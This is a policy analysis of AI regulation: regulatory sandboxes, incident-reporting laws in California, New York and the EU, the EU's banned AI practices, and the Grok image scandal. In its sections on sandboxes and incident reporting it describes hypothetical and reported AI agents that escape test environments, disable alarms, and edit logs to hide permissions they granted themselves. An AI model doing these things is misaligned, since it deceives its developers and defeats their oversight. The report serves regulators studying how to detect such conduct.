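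The 15 per cent estimate depends partly on the unit of money used. Most firms raised nothing in most quarters, and because zero has no logarithm, the study adds one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, changing the unit changes the estimated percentage. Other statistical methods also gave a positive effect, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same sandbox and found that its firms were 4.6 percentage points more likely than similar outsiders to raise money in a given quarter, but that this advantage did not grow after entry. On this reading, the FCA selected stronger firms, but the sandbox did not improve them. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the later one had only 38 sandbox firms in its funding sample and its estimate of the change after entry has a margin of error of about seven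 percentage points either way, which easily includes the earlier study's 3.1. The later study also found that more start-ups appeared and raised money in an industry in the year after a firm from that industry entered the sandbox. Perhaps competitors learned from the participant what the regulator would accept.

More recent evidence is more limited. The FCA's preliminary research found that about 71 per cent of past participants were still active in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026). It is hard to say whether that is good without a survival rate for comparable firms. In the FCA's latest figures, 37 per cent of applications to the sandbox and a related advice service involved AI.

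All of this evidence concerns business outcomes. Neither study measured how quickly products reached the market or how much the FCA learned, and Cornelli and colleagues state that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumers or financial stability. The studies also don't show that a sandbox has prevented a severe harm. To show that, researchers would need to find dangerous products that would have gone on sale if a trial had not stopped them. The FCA could help by publishing how many trials it ended early and why.

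### The EU's late sandboxes

The AI Act requires every member state to set up or take part in at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments moved it to 2 August 2027. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were building one, and 16 had announced no plans. There was still only one running in May 2026, according to *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Spain's sandbox closed its first round in June 2026, and the Spanish agency has promised new calls under the pending bill.

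The new deadline leaves little time for the sandboxes to help companies prepare. Under the amendments, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU. A company that enters a new sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months before then, less than a typical FCA trial.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, attributes the difficulty to the capacity of national authorities, coordination between them, and companies' willingness to take part. Coordination matters because companies may look for the least strict sandbox. On 4 December 2026 the Council announced that member states had agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that these include procedures for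 stopping harmful experiments and guidance on evaluating results. The principles are only a recommendation, but if governments follow them, the next evaluation may be able to draw on more than funding data.

### Why frontier developers stay away

All 12 systems in the Spanish sandbox came from Spanish companies, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. None of the leading frontier developers is Spanish, so none of the systems came from them. This is partly by design, because the EU's sandboxes are open to any provider but aimed at small firms. Under the Commission's draft rules, small firms would take part for free, while larger companies could face a fee. FARI, a Brussels AI institute, argues that the sandboxes should focus mainly on systems that the AI Act regulates, such as high-risk ones, because their purpose is to help with compliance. Under the Act, whether a system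 is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and a frontier model has no single purpose.

The benefits are also worth little to a large developer. OpenAI does not need a regulator's approval to impress investors, and it can afford its own lawyers. More fundamentally, a sandbox can offer relief only from rules that exist. The AI Act does not apply to research and development before a model's release, so a developer gains nothing from an exemption at that stage. Japan's government has even less to offer, because its current AI law places no binding duties on companies. Sandboxes therefore suit countries that already forbid something, and a purely monitoring-first regime would struggle to attract frontier developers to a sandbox.

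The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could create the closest thing to a sandbox for frontier AI. The amendments allow it to set up an EU-level sandbox for systems whose provider also built the underlying model. This could cover a chatbot sold by a frontier developer, but smaller firms have priority, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The sandbox would have started in 2028 under the Commission's original proposal.

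### Could a sandbox work for frontier models?

A government could encourage developers to join a sandbox by offering protection from fines during the trial, or a test report that other countries would accept, which Anthropic has requested in Japan. Developers with good safety results would probably volunteer, but a developer with alarming results would have reason to stay out, even though the regulator most needs to see its model. The government could solve this by requiring the trial before release for models above some capability threshold, but the sandbox would then be a licensing system, and the regime would be prohibition-first for those models.

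The EU has chosen to compel access to frontier models without using a sandbox. The Commission has been able to demand this access since August 2026, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the power took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A sandbox would need more staff per model, because officials would follow each trial for months. They would also depend on the developer for explanations. Ponce Solé warns that such dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which officials come to defend the industry they supervise. The danger seems greater with a handful of very large developers than with a dozen small firms.

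A regulatory sandbox would let officials see near misses. They could run their own tests, read an agent's activity logs and limit who uses the model. If the agent tried to leave its test environment and failed, they could learn of it the same day, whereas under Japan's proposed amendment they would need some suspicion before asking.

A trial reveals much less about rare events than about common ones. Suppose 1,000 people each give a model 20 tasks a day for 180 days, and none of the 3.6 million tasks ends in disaster. If each task has the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the probability of completing *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the trial rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one in 1.2 million. If the public then gives the model a billion tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would cause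 about 800 disasters a day. A model that caused one disaster per 100 million tasks would have a 96 per cent chance of passing the trial, and would then cause about ten a day.

The calculation also makes the trial look more informative than it is, because it assumes that participants resemble later users. People who agree to supervision are unlikely to include anyone planning a biological attack. Electric scooters were much easier to test in a trial, because falls and collisions are common enough to show up in a short one and seldom kill many people at once.

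Regulators can partly overcome this problem by looking for precursors. If a model disables an alarm 1,000 times as often as it causes a disaster, a model that causes a disaster once in 100 million tasks would disable an alarm about 36 times during the trial. Testers can also stage the dangerous situation, which requires far fewer tasks. Both methods require officials to know in advance which behaviour leads to the disaster, and to be willing to stop the trial when they see it, before anyone has been hurt.

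## What incident-reporting laws require

In a sandbox, officials see only the systems that companies choose to bring, whereas incident-reporting laws also cover developers that would rather stay away. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has two reporting duties. Each law defines reportable incidents in its own way, and the definition largely determines whether officials learn of a danger before it hurts anyone.

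### From an event to a warning

Incident reporting takes five steps, and if any of them fails, the others achieve little. Suppose an AI agent at a software company copies customers' passwords to an outside server. Someone first has to notice, perhaps through an automated alarm or a customer's complaint. The company then classifies the event by finding out that the agent was responsible and deciding whether the law covers what it did. If so, the company reports it to a public body. Officials analyse the report and may find that two other companies have described the same flaw. Finally, someone warns the companies that have not yet had the problem.

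AI incidents can be hard to notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI providers screen conversations with fast filters, analyse suspicious ones more slowly, and periodically review stored logs. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The evidence may also be scattered, because the model's developer, the cloud provider and the company that built the final product each see only part of what happened.

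The later steps need capable officials. Bommasani and colleagues note that mandatory cyber-incident reporting in the US is expected to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably far larger. They also warn that companies may not comply, since compliance has sometimes been low even for mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

Incident-reporting laws usually set a deadline only for reporting an incident after it is discovered. A law that requires a report within 15 days of discovery, for example, does not limit how long discovery may take.

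### California's four triggers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four kinds:

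- Someone accesses, alters or removes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or "bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

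Under the act, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

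All these triggers except deception require actual harm. If thieves copy the weights of a leading model, the act does not require the developer to report the theft until someone is injured or killed as a result, and by then the copies may have spread widely. An autonomous cyberattack by an AI agent that caused $300 million in damage but no injuries would also seem to fall outside the definition.

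The deception trigger is therefore the most useful one for detecting precursors. Suppose a developer uses a model to maintain its security software, and the model edits the logs to hide that it has given itself extra permissions. The developer may have to report this even if nobody has been hurt and the model has not been released. But the developer decides whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it has an interest in concluding that it did not. If the model had taken the permissions openly, because nobody had locked them, there would be no deception to report.

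The exception for evaluations is understandable, because researchers provoke deception on purpose and could otherwise overwhelm the office with reports. But it also means that some of the earliest warning signs don't have to be reported.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer that foresaw another kind of imminent danger would have no duty under the act to warn anyone.

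The act requires some reporting even when nothing has gone wrong. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They must do so every three months unless they tell the office they will follow another reasonable schedule. These summaries could reveal warning signs months before an incident, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the act does not let the office demand the full assessment.

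The act also protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. For these employees, it defines an incident slightly more broadly, to include the theft of model weights that leads to property damage. Other employees who find a problem have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

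The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no fine for those that ignore it.

The office must review each report it receives and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The act does not mention warning other developers, and it gives the office no power to order a company to repair or withdraw a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the office and the attorney general will need specialised expertise to evaluate and respond to the reports they receive. Without it, officials could file away a report without understanding its importance.

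### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it has. The second condition makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the internal investigation. In California, a company could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its lawyers finished classifying it.

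New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and large developers pay for it. A company that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps require reports of near misses without a new statute. Supporters of agile governance want this kind of flexibility, but it helps only if the office uses it.

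An amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike California's act, the RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections.

If an equivalent federal reporting rule appears, both states may let companies follow it instead. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California's act does not, so California's Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving reports directly if it approved such a rule.

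### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident" to the national authorities that supervise products on the market. A serious incident is an event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

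The European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents* lists early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73, the AI Act's rule on reporting serious incidents, and gives August 2026 as the rule's starting date. But the main rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

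Article 55 is the more important provision for frontier models. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets incident-reporting deadlines for companies that sign it (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send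 an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

These definitions cover many events that California's exclude. If a chatbot's advice led to a single death, its developer might have to report the death to the AI Office, but would not have to report it in California unless there was also a loss of control or a catastrophe. The code also lists the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured.

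The code states that the AI Act's definitions prevail over it, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that has not yet harmed anyone. The AI Office could reply that losing the weights of a leading model is itself serious harm to property.

The code defines near misses but requires companies to provide data on them only when they seem connected to a serious incident that the company is reporting. A company that had 50 near misses and no serious incident would not have to file an incident report. If the next event of the same kind killed someone, the company would have to provide what it knew about the previous 50.

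| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 73 | EU: Article 55 and the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly from December 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| **Who must report** | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with models in New York | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
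| **Trigger** | Certain injuries, catastrophe, or deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm | Serious harm; the code adds cybersecurity breaches |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| **Do near misses count?** | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | Same as California | No | Only as data in a report on a serious incident |
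| **Does testing before release count?** | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | Same as California | No | Yes under the code, but the AI Act exempts research before release |
| **Who sees the report** | Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other officials | Office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share it with other officials | National authorities | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

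A hypothetical case shows how the deadlines differ. An AI agent controlling hospital equipment escapes its operator's control, and a patient dies on 1 March. The model's developer learns the main facts on 20 March, and its lawyers conclude on 30 March that the death was a critical safety incident. If all three regimes applied, the developer would have to report by 23 March under New York's law, by 30 March under the EU code, and by 4 April under California's law. California's deadline would be 14 April if the incident counted as discovered only when the lawyers reached their conclusion.

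The reporting date varies by up to 22 days depending on which law applies, but none of the deadlines shortens the 19 days before the developer knew about the incident. The EU code does the most to reduce that delay, because it asks signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. California and New York require large developers to publish how they identify incidents, but let them choose the method.

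The result is different if the same agent leaves its test environment, as in some of the incidents of 2026, and enters another company's computers but stops before doing any damage. In California and New York, the developer would have to report this near miss only if the agent had deceived the developer and the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. In the EU, the intrusion might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days, unless the research exemption applied.

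There is a good argument for narrow definitions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports among trivial ones. Officials can then widen the criteria as they learn what they are missing. But if only harms that have already occurred must be reported, officials get little evidence about the precursors they are missing, and may not learn that the criteria are too narrow until after a disaster.

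### What the European Commission can do

The Commission can act with or without a report. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, describes how an inquiry works.

The AI Office may begin with an informal dialogue. The Commission can then request documents and other information, and each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can request access to the model's programming interface or source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

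The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect the company of breaking any rule. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The panel can send an alert before an incident occurs, which gives outsiders one of the few formal ways in these laws to get a precursor officially investigated. But the panel must first learn of the precursor, perhaps from published research or from information the Commission requests on its behalf.

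If the inquiry finds a problem, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. In serious cases, the Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

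Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. This delay leaves a small gap in the coverage of frontier risk, since newer models have long been more capable.

The AI Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". Companies have more reason to answer questions in these dialogues than Japanese companies had to answer voluntary surveys, because the Commission can respond to a refusal with a formal request and a fine. Dialogue also suits a small staff. But the provisions on information requests and evaluations set no fixed timetable, and a danger could develop over a weekend, faster than the Office and even a cooperative company could exchange letters.

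The EU's rules for general-purpose models are still monitoring-first, since a company does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. After a warning, EU officials can investigate and intervene, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services can mainly review the warning and pass it on.

### Gaps between countries

California and the EU are unusual in having such duties. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 measures of their readiness to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It found relatively stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring signs of risk in 16 countries, but only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and only seven for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises. Officials in many countries may therefore be able to spot a problem but have no established way to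 tell others about it.

The assessment is a rough guide. It relied on public documents, so an effective but secret system would score badly, and an impressive plan with few staff might score well. It also combines reporting and near-miss sharing into one measure, which hides whether a country does only one of them. The conference warns against treating its sample as a ranking or drawing conclusions about countries outside it. A few countries host nearly all the leading developers, so counting every country equally gives little indication of how much frontier development the good systems cover.

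Sidhu and colleagues find problems even where reporting systems exist. No near-miss reporting system for AI has been widely adopted, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect such reports. There is also no standard way to sort incidents by severity, so one company may treat an incident as urgent when another would leave it in a queue. If the same fault in a model harms users of 200 products, it is unclear whether officials should count one incident or 200.

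The forms also differ. The Commission's draft template for high-risk systems has fields for details such as a product's serial number and software version, while the OECD's framework focuses more on how people were using the system and how much autonomy it had. A company could describe the same event accurately on both forms, and an analyst could still be unable to match the two reports. Sidhu and colleagues propose a common template but leave open whether a report should explain an incident's cause or only identify cases for officials to investigate. An initial report filed within two days can probably only identify those cases.

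### What public databases can show

Researchers who cannot see confidential reports often use public databases instead. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine-learning model to find news stories about harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, also accepts submissions from the public and includes events that nearly caused harm.

These collections are good evidence that a kind of harm has occurred, and in what setting. Researchers have used them to compare the risks developers expected with the harms people suffered. The collections can also help enforce the law, because an official who finds an incident in a database can ask why the developer never reported it.

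Incident databases built from news reports are poor evidence of how often harm occurs. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents one year and journalists cover 10 per cent of them, so the database gains 100 entries. The next year there are 800 incidents, but public interest has grown and journalists cover 20 per cent, so it gains 160. The database shows a 60 per cent rise, although incidents fell by 20 per cent. Incident counts also need to be compared with usage, because a model with ten times as many users may cause more incidents while being safer per task.

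Press-based databases have the weakest coverage of the events that matter most for catastrophic risk. Journalists seldom hear about a model deceiving its developer inside a company's own network unless the company or an employee tells them. A Stanford University group that tracks transparency found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly reported incidents, according to the news site CalMatters.

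### California's first public summary

Official reports could fill part of this gap. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027 under Section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, and New York's first is due a year later.

California's report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so readers will not learn which company or model was involved. The original reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act does not require the report to cover the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, and the attorney general will report separately on whistleblowers. The report will also omit most near misses, because companies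 do not have to report them.

These limits will make a low number hard to interpret. A report of no incidents could mean that frontier models caused no serious trouble in 2026, that the trouble fell outside the four triggers, that developers classified it as less serious, or that nobody noticed it. The office may also publish little more than a total, for fear that any detail would identify one of the few frontier developers.

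The office could still publish the typical delay between an incident and its report without naming anyone. Its reporting form must include the date of each incident, and the office knows when each report arrived. That delay would combine the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it took to classify and report it. To separate them, the office would need the date of discovery, which the act does not require the form to include, though the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems does.

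## The EU's banned AI practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned eight AI practices since 2 February 2025 and two more since 2 December 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act was the first law in the world to impose such bans. A ban lets officials act before anyone has reported harm, whereas they can use an incident report only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed.

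A company or an official assesses the risk of most AI systems product by product, but legislators have already assessed the risk of the banned practices. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly chapter, describes this as a top-down approach. Officials still have to judge individual cases, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices*. But they only have to decide whether a product fits the definition of a banned practice, not whether it is dangerous enough to ban.

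### Eight practices and their limits

The table summarises the eight original bans, based on the copy of Article 5 at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Banned practice | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if the technique distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Same |
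| Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
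| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Does not apply to medical or safety uses |
| Sorting people by their biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Does not apply to labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Does not apply to three purposes, under strict conditions |

A company breaks the law if it sells, supplies or uses an AI system for a banned practice. The AI Act does not apply to purely military or national security systems, research before release, or people's purely personal use of AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's February 2025 guidelines extend the bans to general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Under the guidelines, misuse also counts as use, and companies are expected not to release systems that are reasonably likely to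 behave in a banned way.

Several bans are narrower than their names suggest. If a city refused someone public housing because an algorithm had marked them down for returning library books late, that would be illegal social scoring. A bank that scores loan applicants on their repayment history is probably acting lawfully, though the AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk.

Most systems that escape a ban through an exception also count as high-risk, and the legislators meant the high-risk rules to cover them. But the main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a company whose practice falls just outside the definition of a banned one has few duties under the AI Act, although privacy and discrimination law still apply.

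### Hard case: emotion recognition at work

The AI Act bans call centres from monitoring employees with software that detects anger in their voices. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban does not cover using such software only on customers, so that staff can prepare for a difficult call. A manager could move from lawful to banned use by changing a setting, so an inspector would have to examine how the call centre had configured the software.

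Article 5 refers to inferring emotions without specifying the type of data used, but the guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. The ban therefore doesn't cover an employer that uses AI to judge workers' moods from the wording of their emails. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

The safety exception is also less clear than it looks. The European Commission gives monitoring a pilot's fatigue as an example, yet a recital in the AI Act classifies fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. Such monitoring falls outside the ban on either reading. But a haulage company that wanted to detect anger in its drivers would need the exception, and would have to show that the purpose was to prevent accidents.

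Privacy law sometimes restricts AI uses that Article 5 does not ban. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, well under €1 million, for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. The authority needed no AI-specific ban to act, and Article 5's ban on emotion recognition does not cover customers.

### Hard case: live facial recognition by police

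Police can use live facial recognition at a railway station to find a man suspected of armed robbery only if their country has passed a law permitting it. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years and be on a list of 16 serious crimes, which includes armed robbery but not pickpocketing. The other two permitted purposes are finding victims or missing people, and preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life.

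The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and obtain approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

These conditions limit how often police scan crowds, but they do not make the scans accurate. The European Commission warns that even an error rate of 0.1 per cent matters in a crowded station. If 200,000 people pass through in a day, that rate would produce about 200 false matches in a search for one man. Police may not rely on a match alone for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, so an officer would have to check each match.

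The ban on biometric identification covers only live identification for law enforcement. Police may search recorded footage for a suspect with prior authorisation, and a supermarket that scans its customers' faces is subject to privacy law instead. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, a measure aimed at Pride marches. Attending such a gathering is too minor an offence for live recognition to be legal under Article 5. If police matched faces from recordings afterwards, the ban might not apply. The AI Act counts identification after a short delay as live, to prevent evasion, but does not say how long a short delay is. At the time, no authority had the power under the Act to settle the question.

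### Penalties and enforcers

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €700 million. For small firms the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

Three kinds of body share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems used by EU institutions, and national authorities handle the rest.

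Amendments in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gave the AI Office stronger powers. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to explain its systems. If a company resists, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

National enforcement is more scattered. Ireland's bill of February 2026 divided enforcement of the bans among the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection commission. Each body knows its own field, but a worker who suspects that software is inferring her emotions from her face may not know where to complain.

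### When enforcement began, and what it has produced

Sources disagree about when enforcement of the bans began. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025, while the Commission gives 2 August 2026. Both dates come from Article 113, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces in its amended form (*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The chapter on penalties began to apply in August 2025. The chapter on market surveillance, which gives authorities their powers to investigate, is not among the article's listed exceptions, so it began to apply on the general starting date of 2 August 2026. For a year, the law provided for fines for banned practices, but no authority had the AI Act's powers to investigate a violation. The Commission's date is therefore the right one for official enforcement, although a victim could in principle have gone to a national court earlier.

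The bans have almost no enforcement record. Early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. In May the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted a lack of practical experience with the bans and said that countries were still choosing their authorities. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5. The enforcement powers had begun only four months earlier, and the AI Office may take that long just to tell a national authority whether it will pursue a case.

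Regulators have used privacy law to punish some of the conduct that Article 5 bans. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a database of faces scraped from the internet. Article 5 now explicitly bans this practice, but Clearview had argued that EU law did not apply to it, and a second law does not make it easier to enforce penalties against a company without European offices.

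A ban can also work without fines if companies withdraw or change products to comply, but there is little public evidence that this has happened. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering software that inferred emotions from faces, but the draft AI Act did not then ban emotion recognition at work, so the ban cannot have been the reason. Companies may have dropped features quietly or never built them. Researchers could check by comparing the features that the same companies sold in Europe and elsewhere before and after February 2025. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether the bans prevented much.

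### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. Governments with very different AI policies had to respond to Grok at the same time.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, both using powers over online content. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Two days later Kimi Onoda, the Japanese minister responsible for AI policy, said the government had asked X to improve its safeguards and would consider legal measures if it did not. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February.

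Japan made its request quickly, but X had already announced its main change, so it is hard to credit soft law with the result. The blocks came before the change, but so did investigations in other countries and much bad publicity. Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest because they already had broad powers to block a service, and those powers did not depend on an AI law of either kind.

The EU's eight banned practices did not cover these images. The European Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not apply, because the images do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The list of specific bans had missed a serious and fairly predictable harm, so the EU had to rely on a more general law.

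Only new legislation can add a ban to Article 5. When several governments and groups in the European Parliament asked for a ban on sexual deepfakes, there was already a bill they could amend. On 19 November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the AI Act, which contained no new bans. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Finland warned that adding banned practices could complicate and delay the bill.

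Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and it was signed on 8 July (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026), and the new bans took effect on 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal. The process would probably have taken much longer if a bill had not already been under discussion.

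The Commission's monitoring added little to this. The Commission must review every year whether Article 5 needs changing. For its first review, it examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had collected between January 2024 and May 2025. It judged about 30 per cent worth closer study, and roughly two-thirds of those, or some 750, concerned the banned practices. Sexual deepfakes were among the problems it flagged, so evidence of them existed at least seven months before the Grok scandal. But the Commission sent the review to the legislators on 20 May 2026, almost two weeks after negotiators had agreed on the ban.

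### What the new bans forbid

The first new ban covers AI systems that make or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council of the EU set two alternative tests for companies that supply such systems. A company breaks the law if the system's purpose is to make this material. It also breaks the law if the system foreseeably and repeatedly makes it without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse.

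In early January, Grok would probably have failed the second test, because ordinary users could get the images by asking. With adequate safeguards it would be lawful, even if someone occasionally bypassed them. The AI Office would handle such a case because Grok is part of a very large platform. A teenager who made a picture of a classmate for private amusement would fall outside the AI Act but could still be breaking criminal law.

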